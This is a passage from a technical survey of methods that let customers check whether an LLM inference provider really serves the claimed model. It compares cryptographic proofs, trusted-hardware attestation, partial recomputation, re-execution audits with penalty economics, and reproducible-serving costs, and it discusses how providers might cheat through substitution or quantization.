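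FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick and the 16-bit model had different most likely tokens at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks, so the effect on answers is unclear. These mismatches weaken the spot check with 21 proofs, because an honest provider that served the 16-bit model would fail up to 9.4 percent of them. Distinguishing that provider from one with 20 percent mismatches, with a 1 percent error rate in each direction, takes about 230 proofs by the sample-size formula for token mismatches. Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by checking a sample of the floating-point operations directly.

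### Which attacks a full proof excludes

A proof of the whole answer rules out model substitution and distillation mimicry, because the substitute's weights do not match the commitment.

The proof also rules out any further quantization of the committed model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would change the sums, and the proof would fail. Rounding the activations or the KV cache would also make it fail, since the equations fix every intermediate value.

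A provider that skips layers or drops earlier context also violates the equations. In a mixture-of-experts model, Sable proves that the provider used the experts with the highest router scores, so the provider cannot activate fewer without being detected. Sable's rule for ending answers detects early stopping.

A hidden instruction, such as a request to reason briefly, is part of the model's input. Sable's client must therefore receive every input token and reject a proof that includes a hidden prefix. This protects the customer, but Sable in its current form is unsuitable for providers that keep their system prompts or the model's reasoning secret.

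A provider could generate a response with a cheaper model and then run the claimed model's prefill over it. This gains nothing if the provider has to prove every token choice, because it must replace every drafted token that breaks the claimed model's sampling rule. FlashProve's default setting does not require proof of every token, and the attack still works on the tokens it leaves out.

Replay is harder to exclude. Sable's nonce exposes long stored answers only when sampling is random. At temperature 0, a provider can return a stored answer with a valid proof. Solberg considers this harmless because the answer is correct. The customer may still object to paying for computation the provider did not repeat.

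No proof can stop a provider from refusing to answer. With random sampling, a provider could refuse requests until a nonce gave a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. An honest Sable provider may also have to refuse some requests, because the integer version is undefined when certain values become too large. If the weights are public, the client can confirm that such a refusal was necessary by running the integer version itself.

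### Delegating matrix products to an untrusted server

A client that knows the weights but cannot run the model has an option that takes much less computation. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, unrelated to the Llama model of the same name, in which the server multiplies matrices by vectors. The client handles attention, normalisation and other non-linear steps, which take comparatively little work.

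Freivalds' check does not help directly, because to check that Mx = y for a matrix M and a vector x, the client would have to multiply a random vector by M, which takes as much work as computing Mx. Using a random vector that is mostly zeros takes much less work, but then the client checks only a few entries of y. If the random vector has 40 non-zero numbers and y has 4,096 entries, the client would find a single wrong entry about 1 percent of the time.

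Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error in y over many entries of a longer vector. If every error changes at least a fifth of the encoded entries, forty random checks would miss one with a probability of about 0.8⁴⁰, or one in 7,500, and the client can run more checks to reduce the risk. Encoding M is slow, but anyone can do it once for each public model, and anyone else can verify the result. The protection holds however much computing power a dishonest server has.

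In verification-only mode, the system works as follows:

1. The client sends its prompt, and the server runs the whole model.
2. The server streams the result of every matrix-vector product to the client.
3. The client repeats the non-linear steps, which give it the correct input for each product.
4. It checks the products together, either after each token or at the end of the answer.

The server does almost no extra work. Merbaum and colleagues tested two clients, a laptop with no separate GPU and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU, over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. On Qwen3-32B, the clients generated tokens 81 to 270 times as fast as they could by running the model themselves. On the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which neither could run, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single output token of the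 same model when handling one request at a time.

Maverick also has a much smaller accuracy gap. It uses integers only for the matrix products and returns to floating point between them. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04 percent for two Qwen models and by 0.2 percent for Llama 4, compared with 8.3 percent for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B.

The method works only for models with public weights, and the client must receive and process far more data than the text of the answer. A phone on a slow connection would probably be much slower than the test laptop. A separate privacy mode hides the prompt from the server by adding random numbers to each vector, but every product then requires another exchange of messages. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend that mode for machines in the same data centre, where a trusted GPU can pass most of its work to untrusted ones.

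## Trusted hardware and attestation

Trusted hardware adds far less computation than a full cryptographic proof. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. The chip encrypts the environment's memory, disables debugging tools and signs a statement, called an attestation, about the code it has loaded. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the attestation.

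### How attestation works

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running models in such environments. Its aim is to keep prompts and weights secret, but with one addition it can also expose a dishonest provider:

1. The provider starts the environment, and the processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The software fetches the encrypted weights and sends an attestation to a key server, which releases the decryption key only to approved software.
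3. The software hashes the weights and adds the result to the data that the chip will sign.
4. It creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the environment, and the public key goes into the data to be signed, along with the client's nonce.
5. The processor signs the data with a key that the chip maker has certified. A GPU with its own protected mode signs a second report.
6. The client checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the hashes of the code and weights with published values.
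7. The client encrypts its prompt with the public key, so that only the environment can read it.

The hash of the weights is added because the measured program in the original design is a general loader. The loader can run many different models, so its measurement alone does not identify the model.

### Tying the answer to the environment

A hash of the weights shows which file a machine loaded, but not which machine handled a request. A provider could load the claimed model on one protected machine, show every customer its attestation, and answer them all from cheaper servers. The environment must therefore sign each answer, using a key that the attestation covers. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, have the hardware sign

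H(q) ‖ H(r) ‖ nonce

where H is a hash function, q the prompt, r the answer, and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. If anyone replaces the answer after the environment has signed it, H(r) no longer matches and the client can reject it.

A router in front of the environment is a further risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two places where encryption can end. If it ends at the provider's front server, that server can read the prompt and send it to another model. If it ends inside the environment, a router can delay or drop the request but cannot read it or sign a false answer. This protects only a client that checks the attestation itself, because a customer who sees only the router's reply still has to trust the router.

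### What attested code can still do

Attestation identifies the code without showing whether it is honest. A program could load the published 16-bit weights, hash them correctly and then round them to 4 bits before using them. To exclude each form of cheating, the client needs more than a valid signature on the answer:

| Cheat | What the client must also know |
|---|---|
| Model substitution or distillation mimicry | The claimed model's hash, and that the code uses no other weights |
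| Quantization fraud | The number formats the code uses for weights, activations and the KV cache |
| Partial execution | The settings for layers, experts, context and answer length, and any hidden instructions |
| Replay | That the code keeps no stored answers |
| Cheap generation with later prefill | That the code draws every token from the claimed model |
| Inflated token counts | That the code counts the tokens and signs the total |

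Serving programs usually read many of these settings from a separate file when they start, so the signed data must cover that file too.

The client can learn the rest only from the source code, or from someone who has read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend sharing the source with every party that relies on it and using a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets the same program and therefore the same measurement. Without a reproducible build, the provider could publish one program's source code and run a version with extra functions. The client should also refuse environments running in debug mode, which lets an operator monitor them, and old versions with known flaws.

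### Attested services in 2026

Several companies now sell inference of this kind, mainly to protect customers' privacy. In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added protected hardware to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own deployment. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. An auditor looking only for leaks could approve software that quantizes the model or shortens its context, so a customer worried about those changes would need to ask for an audit that covers them too.

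*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among the smaller providers that use TEEs as a selling point, and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. It also describes public logs of attestations and code changes, which let an auditor check later what ran on a given day.

Protected hardware does not guarantee that a service is secure. A researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs all its inference in TEEs. The incident concerned leaked prompts and is not evidence that Phala substituted models.

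### Overheads on current GPUs

Measured slowdowns from protected mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. On Nvidia's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it lowered throughput by 4 to 8 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found throughput losses of 15 and 17.5 percent, and increases of 22 and 28 percent in the wait for the first token. On the newer B200, the results in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) varied widely with the software.

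| GPU and source | Model and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| H100, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 1.5% |
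| Eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | About 3% |

In protected mode, the GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because communication is encrypted. In one test with vLLM, producing the next token for every user in a batch took about 185 commands, which added 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so throughput fell by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In standard SGLang, protected mode also forces the GPU to wait while each new token travels back to the processor, and a modified version avoids this wait.

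A fixed delay matters less when each step does more work. On the H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found that overhead was high for short inputs and small batches, and fell as inputs and batches grew. With several GPUs, the traffic between them also needs encryption, and Asad and Grunseid lost about 14 percent of performance on eight B200s when answers were only 256 tokens long. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and did not measure how long attestation or starting the environment takes. Even so, a provider that tunes its software can probably offer attested inference with little overhead.

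### Trust in the chip maker and the machine's holder

Attestation means a client no longer has to take the provider's word for what the service runs, but the client has to trust the companies that design and make the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list risks that even a careful provider cannot remove, including flaws in the processor or GPU, tampering before delivery, and theft of the keys that sign attestations. A thief with a signing key could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran in a protected environment.

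They also list physical access. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated physical attacks on protected environments in current Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases recovered keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products' threat models exclude such attacks, so the data centre's own security has to prevent them.

This exclusion matters more for detecting fraud than for protecting privacy in a large cloud. A company that rents a protected machine from a cloud operator mostly fears other tenants, intruders and individual employees, few of whom can open the server unobserved. A client checking for fraud suspects the provider itself, which may own the machine. The provider would also need only one successful attack, since it could use a single working key to forge attestations for any number of requests until the chip maker revoked it.

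The risk is therefore greatest in open networks, where anyone can contribute a computer from home. It is smaller when the provider rents machines in a guarded data centre, because the provider would need help from the centre's staff. A client that relies on this protection needs evidence of where the machine is, which ordinary code attestation does not provide.

### VeriAttn

Many GPUs have no protected mode. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, in which a protected CPU checks the work of an ordinary GPU. The CPU has much the same role as the client in Maverick, but it sits next to the GPU, so the large intermediate results don't have to cross the internet.

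Attention scores the relevance of each earlier token, takes the exponential of each score, and uses the results as weights in a sum of the value vectors. Earlier designs of this kind sent the scores back to the CPU for the exponentials, which was slow. VeriAttn runs all three steps on the GPU and checks them in two ways.

For the weighted sums, the CPU uses a version of Freivalds' check with random numbers from a normal distribution. It accepts small differences, because the GPU works in floating point. For the exponentials, it relies on the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If the GPU returns y₁, y₂ and so on for scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the CPU picks secret whole numbers aᵢ and tests whether

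ln(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

up to rounding. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, so the correct exponentials are 2.718 and 7.389. With secret numbers 3 and 1, the right side is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5, and so is the left. If the GPU returned 7.0 instead of 7.389, the left side would be 4.946. The CPU needs only one logarithm for a whole row of exponentials.

Chen and colleagues tested these checks on Qwen3-14B by changing entries in the GPU's results by 1 percent or by 0.01, whichever was larger. The CPU detected all 4,000 faults and rejected none of 4,000 correct results. Checking took 11 to 20 times less time than repeating the calculations. But the faults were artificial, and the tests did not include a provider that used lower precision throughout attention, which might cause many small errors that stay within the allowed rounding.

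Across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the earlier split design on prompts of 6,000 tokens, and 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast when generating 10,000 tokens. It was also 2.2 to 5.2 times as fast as running the whole model on the protected CPU. The generation test favours VeriAttn, which is designed for KV caches that overflow the GPU, because the researchers limited the GPU's cache to 2,000 tokens. The full cache for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would have taken about 1.4 GB of the GPU's 96 GB. The researchers did not compare VeriAttn with an unprotected GPU, so its slowdown relative to ordinary service is unknown.

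The protected CPU controls each step and checks the GPU's results before using them. So if the attested code also chooses the tokens, a provider cannot generate the answer with a cheaper model and obtain the evidence later.

### AFTUNE

IMMACULATE recomputes a whole audited request in a protected environment. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, recomputes only sampled parts of the model, so the environment never has to hold all of it. Like IMMACULATE, it is designed for models whose weights the client may not see:

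1. The provider publishes a hash of the weights in advance.
2. It answers requests on its usual GPUs and records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of consecutive layers. It sends the client hashes of these records.
3. The client then chooses which blocks to check.
4. A protected CPU at the provider loads the weights and recorded input of each chosen block, and compares them with the hashes.
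5. It recomputes the block and accepts it if the result is close enough to the recorded output. The client learns only whether the block passed.

Recording the activations increased response time by 4 to 14 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and by 7 to 15 percent for Qwen3-14B. The recordings took up 0.8 to 3.8 MB per request. A check took 6 to 27 seconds on the protected CPU, which had only 16 GB of memory. Larger blocks reduced the amount recorded but slowed the checks.

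If a provider's records come from a completely different model, every block will fail its check, so checking one is enough. If the provider alters one block out of eight, checking one block at random has a one in eight chance of finding it.

The tolerance for rounding is a more serious weakness. In 16-bit arithmetic, recomputing an honest result often produced errors as large as the smallest changes to the activations that would make the model choose another token. A malicious provider could hide such changes among the rounding errors, although finding them in time to answer a live request would be difficult. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference. But its default setting is 16 bits, which the timing tests appear to have used. Serving at 32 bits doubles the size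 of the weights, to 280 GB for Llama-3-70B, so the overhead of a secure version could be much higher than 15 percent.

AFTUNE also treats each request as a single pass through the model and has no rule for how the provider samples the tokens. A provider could generate the output by a cheaper method, then run the claimed model over the finished text in a prefill pass. This would produce genuine activations for every block, and the provider would pass the check.

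### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI propose further checks for blockchain-based networks in case someone breaks the hardware. The client accepts an attested answer at once, but the answer becomes final only after a period in which others can challenge it. The network also requires a zero-knowledge proof for about 1 percent of cases, chosen at random. A provider caught cheating loses money it deposited in advance.

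The paper compares this with a scheme that pays providers according to how highly a small judge model rates their answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to score well with the judge received 0.89, almost as high as the genuine 70-billion-parameter model's 0.91. Human raters gave the smaller model 0.52 and the larger one 0.88, so the judge could not protect customers from this substitute.

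The performance results come from simulations and published hardware figures. Chan and colleagues report an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of 7 cents per request, compared with more than 1,200 seconds and about $45 when every answer is proved. By their own formulas, proving 1 percent of answers would add at least 12 seconds to the average delay and 45 cents to the average cost, so the reported averages leave out the proofs. They also claim 99 percent of the throughput of a centralised service, although they assume that protected hardware slows inference by 15 to 20 percent.

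The network keeps a list of approved program measurements for each model. A matching measurement identifies the model only if the program accepts just one set of weights. A general loader, like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, would pass this check whichever model it loaded.

Challenges are also hard to make. A challenger must rerun the request and get exactly the same output, which nondeterminism makes difficult. The client encrypted the prompt so that only the protected environment could read it, so nobody else can rerun the request unless the client shares the prompt.

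## Re-execution, audit rates and penalties

A network that can confiscate a provider's deposit, as Chan and colleagues propose, only has to check answers often enough that cheating loses money on average. The usual check is re-execution, in which another machine runs the same request and the network compares the results.

### The penalty condition

Let g be the money a provider gains by cheating on one request, p the probability that the network audits that request, d the probability that an audit detects the cheating, and S the penalty. Cheating earns g and costs p·d·S on average, so it does not pay when

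p·d·S > g

Suppose a request sells for 1 cent, honest service costs the provider 0.8 cents, and a smaller model costs 0.3 cents. The gain g is then 0.5 cents. If the network audits 1 percent of requests and each audit detects cheating 90 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.5/(0.01 × 0.9), or about 56 cents. If the network audits only one request in 1,000, the penalty must exceed about $5.56.

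The formula does not depend on how often the provider cheats. Cheating on one request in ten brings a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the risk, so a provider cannot make cheating profitable by doing it rarely. By contrast, the detection rate of tests that pool many answers falls as substitution becomes rarer. This argument holds only if the provider cannot recognise an audit before it answers and the deposit covers everything it can gain before the network reacts. At ten requests per second, the provider in the example would gain $180 from an hour of constant cheating, so if the network takes an hour to react, the deposit must be more than $180.

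Honest providers are sometimes penalized too. If f is the false positive rate, an honest provider loses p·f·S per request on average. Honesty is therefore more profitable than cheating only if p·(d − f)·S > g, and honest providers stay in business only if p·f·S is less than their profit per request. VeriLLM, a system described below, reportedly has a detection rate of 99.85 percent and a false positive rate of 1.9 percent. At those rates, with 1 percent of requests audited and the example's profit of 0.2 cents per request, the penalty must be between 51 cents and $10.53.

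At a million requests a day, the network would audit 10,000 and wrongly punish the honest provider 190 times. A $1 penalty would take $190 of the provider's $2,000 daily profit, but a $100 penalty would take $19,000. This limits how far the network can raise the penalty to make up for rare audits. The network can reduce false positives by punishing a provider only after several failures, as Guo and colleagues do in IMMACULATE. This helps less if the failures have a lasting cause, such as an unusual GPU whose outputs fail every audit.

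### Re-execution with exact equality

If honest machines always produce identical results, false positives largely disappear. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built on this principle. Each request specifies the model, software, GPU type and sampling seed. The provider signs hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes both texts in encrypted form. For a limited time, anyone can demand that a randomly chosen committee rerun the request. The members vote on whether their output matches the provider's byte for byte, and the provider loses its deposit unless at least two-thirds say it does.

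The committee reruns encrypted requests inside trusted hardware. Many machines each hold part of the decryption key and release their part only to a verifier with a valid attestation, so the customer does not have to make the prompt public. An exact rerun also exposes a provider that generates tokens by a less expensive method and runs prefill on them afterward, because the committee generates the tokens itself.

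Alves and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs. Hashes of the logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. Hashes from an A100 and an H100 never matched, so each GPU type needs its own verifiers. The network also assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the total deposits.

### Proof of Sampling

Someone still has to request the rerun, and customers seldom notice that an answer came from a slightly worse model. Outsiders who are rewarded for catching cheaters earn nothing while every provider is honest, and if they stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again.

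Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, assume that a provider receives 1.2 times the cost of computing an answer, a provider caught cheating loses 150 times that cost, and whoever catches it gains 100 times that cost. They calculate that, in equilibrium, providers cheat on about 1 percent of requests and outsiders check about 0.7 percent, so nearly all the cheating goes undetected.

In their own protocol, the network orders the checks itself:

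1. It picks a provider at random, which computes and submits an answer.
2. With probability p, it then picks one or more validators at random. They compute the answer again without seeing the first one.
3. If all the answers match, it pays everyone.
4. If they differ, an arbitration process decides who was wrong, and each dishonest participant loses S.

Let C be the cost of computing the answer, R the payment for it and r the fraction of the network's nodes that the provider controls. With one validator, a provider that skips the work saves C. It loses both the payment and the penalty if the validator is a node it does not control, which happens with probability p(1 − r). Honesty pays better if

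p(1 − r)(R + S) > C

This is the penalty condition again, with C as the gain, 1 − r as the detection rate, and the lost payment added to the penalty. For r = 10 percent and the amounts above, p must exceed 0.735 percent. Zhang and Wang, both of Hyperbolic Labs, conclude that universal honesty is then the only Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and "pure" means that nobody decides at random whether to cheat.

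The conclusion assumes that two wrong answers never match unless the nodes collude. The protocol makes this doubtful because it gives both machines the same seed and uses reproducible arithmetic so that honest answers will match. Two providers that independently download the same 4-bit version of the model will then return the same wrong answer. If half the validators use that version, an audit catches it only half the time. Arbitration does not solve the problem, because it is a vote in which two-thirds of the nodes decide. If nearly all of them run the 4-bit version, the honest node loses its deposit, so universal cheating can also be an equilibrium.

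A validator could also copy the first answer and collect its payment without doing any work. Proof of Sampling stops validators from copying a stranger's answer by hiding all answers until every validator has finished. It cannot prevent copying between machines with the same owner, and in a network that anyone can join, it may be unclear how many nodes one owner has registered. The necessary audit rate rises to 1.3 percent if the provider controls half the nodes. If it controls 90 percent, the rate rises to 6.6 percent, and the provider would also win every arbitration vote.

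### VeriLLM

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, check every request, but with a cheaper method than full re-execution. Each node holds a slice of the model's layers and pays a deposit:

1. For each slice, a scheduler randomly assigns one node to run the request and several others to verify it. Anyone can check that the scheduler did not choose the random numbers.
2. The running nodes pass hidden states from slice to slice and sign a Merkle root for each one.
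3. When the answer is complete, each verifier runs the whole text through its slice in one prefill pass. It starts from the recorded output of the previous slice, so all the slices can be checked at once.
4. The verifier publishes a commitment to its own hidden state for the last token. Only then does it receive the running node's states, compare them and commit to a verdict.
5. A program on a blockchain selects random positions in the committed state, and the verifier reveals its numbers there. If it skipped the work, it will almost certainly reveal wrong numbers and lose its deposit.
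6. The majority of verifiers decides. A rejected provider can pay for a second vote by a larger committee and gets the fee back if it wins.

Wang and colleagues send inference and verification jobs through the same interface so that nodes cannot behave differently when they verify. A node could probably still tell the jobs apart soon after they start, because a node running inference receives new tokens one at a time, while a verifier receives the finished text.

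The researchers estimate that verification takes about 1 percent as much work as inference. When they timed a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' prefill took 33, or 2.6 percent as long. On a busy service where prefill has only three to five times the throughput of decode, one verifier would do 20 to 33 percent as much work as the provider, and three together would do 60 to 100 percent.

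The tests against quantized models used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose final hidden state has 3,584 numbers. When an Apple M4 processor and an RTX 5090 graphics card both ran the original model, 1,240 of the numbers were identical and only one had a different exponent. When the graphics card ran a 4-bit version, 29 were identical and about 600 had different exponents. Wang and colleagues also report detecting more than 99.9 percent of runs with 8-bit weights and activations.

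They report detecting over 99.8 percent of answers that a small model wrote and the claimed model then processed by prefill. To do this, verifiers must check tokens throughout the answer. But the rule for the on-chain check covers only the last token and requires it to be the claimed model's most likely choice. A small model would often pass that check, and an honest provider that samples at random would sometimes fail it.

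Wang and colleagues first described VeriLLM as secure if a single verifier is honest. Even if the others outvoted it, that verifier could submit a zero-knowledge proof that the answer was wrong, if it had the resources to produce one. A later version assumes that a majority of the network's nodes are honest, although its discussion of limitations still requires only one honest verifier per task. The difference matters because committees are small. If 70 percent of nodes are honest, a random committee of three has a dishonest majority 22 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, a second committee needs about 58 members to reach the right verdict 99 percent of the time.

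### Refereed delegation

A vote is unnecessary if someone can determine with little computation which of two conflicting answers is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this from Gensyn, a company that works on outsourced machine learning. The client sends the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee looks for the first step where their computations diverged. The referee needs little computing power and can be the client itself.

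Suppose two providers return different 500-token answers, and each can supply a hash of the model's state after every token. The referee compares the hashes after token 250, which match, and then the hashes after token 375, which differ, so the first difference lies in between. The referee keeps halving the interval and finds the exact token in nine comparisons. Verde reduces the number of messages by having the providers send many hashes at once.

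Verde then repeats the search within that token's computation. The providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where they disagree. If they disagree about its inputs or about which operation the model calls for, the referee can resolve the dispute using the model's published structure and earlier hashes. If they differ only on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

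The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. Sending every request to two providers at least doubles the cost, but a network can duplicate only the fraction p needed to meet the penalty condition.

The search works only if honest providers' results match bit for bit, because hashes cannot show whether a difference came from rounding or fraud. If two honest providers used GPUs that round differently, the search would find a mismatch at the first operation where their rounding differed. The referee's result could match at most one of them, and the other would lose its deposit.

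### What reproducible serving costs

Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on different GPUs. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute many entries in parallel while adding the terms of each one in a fixed order. It took 98 percent longer than ordinary software to run inference on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it took 58 percent longer on an A100 and 218 percent longer on the older T4. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, so the slowdown relative to a normal 16-bit service would be larger.

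Making results reproducible on one type of GPU is easier, but most current methods still slow the server considerably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, compared with 61.5 percent in the test by Thinking Machines. One customer's request can also slow down everyone else's. In an experiment in *LLM-42*, the throughput of a server handling 11 requests at once fell by 56 percent when one of them required a reproducible answer.

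*CoRun* reports that batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result at every batch size, cut throughput by up to 74 percent. Its own system keeps the fast standard kernels, but processes each prompt alone and pads every decoding batch with dummy tokens to a fixed size, such as 256. Throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than with the batch-invariant kernels. The gain disappears when few people use the server, because most of each batch is then padding.

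Some of these deterministic modes also produce different logits in decoding and prefill. *Vosti* compares the logits from decoding an answer with those from a later prefill of the same text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one of SGLang's deterministic configurations gave identical logits at only 3 of 384 positions. With Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang all produced mismatches. A verifier that rechecks by prefill therefore cannot require exact equality from a provider using such a mode.

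The system in *Vosti* matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and its design has a machine-checked proof. It decoded 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than standard software, and it runs on only one GPU. Neither this system nor the one in *CoRun* guarantees the same result on different hardware, so a network using either must still group providers by GPU type.

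### Comparison among nodes

A network can avoid needing exact arithmetic by comparing the meaning of answers. On the Gaia network, more than 1,000 nodes may promise to run the same model. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes that approved validators repeatedly send questions to all the nodes in such a group. The validators turn each answer into an embedding and flag nodes whose answers lie far from the others. A flagged node can lose its rewards, its place in the group or its deposit.

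The researchers put 20 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, 25 times each. They report that the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers. This ratio overstates how easy the models were to separate, because the distance combines the differences across all 1,536 numbers in an embedding, while the scatter is an average per number. Combined the same way, the scatter is about 39 times larger, between 0.17 and 0.24, which is similar to the distances of 0.16 to 0.31 between models. Averaging 25 answers can still reveal differences of this size. The researchers did not test quantized copies, whose answers would be much closer in meaning to the original's.

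Yuan and colleagues say that the method works when most nodes are honest. If 60 percent of the nodes run the same cheaper model, their answers form the main cluster and the honest nodes become the outliers. The network then penalizes the honest nodes, which encourages them to switch as well. Refereed delegation works better when 60 percent of providers cheat, because the client gets the right answer if at least one of the chosen providers is honest, even if that provider is outnumbered. Two randomly chosen providers would both be cheating 36 percent of the time, and five would all be cheating 8 percent of the time.

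### Why open weights matter

All these schemes need independent machines that can run the claimed model. Zhang and Wang assume that everyone in the network has access to the model, and Verde's referee needs the weights used in the disputed operation. Networks that serve open-weight models can meet these requirements because anyone with suitable hardware can join as a provider or a verifier.

A company that keeps its weights secret controls every machine that can rerun a request. In the Proof of Sampling formula, r is then 1 and the left side is zero, so no audit rate or penalty is high enough. Refunds, damages or the loss of customers could still deter such a company, but the evidence would have to come from a method that does not require outsiders to have the weights, such as a cryptographic proof or IMMACULATE's random audits.
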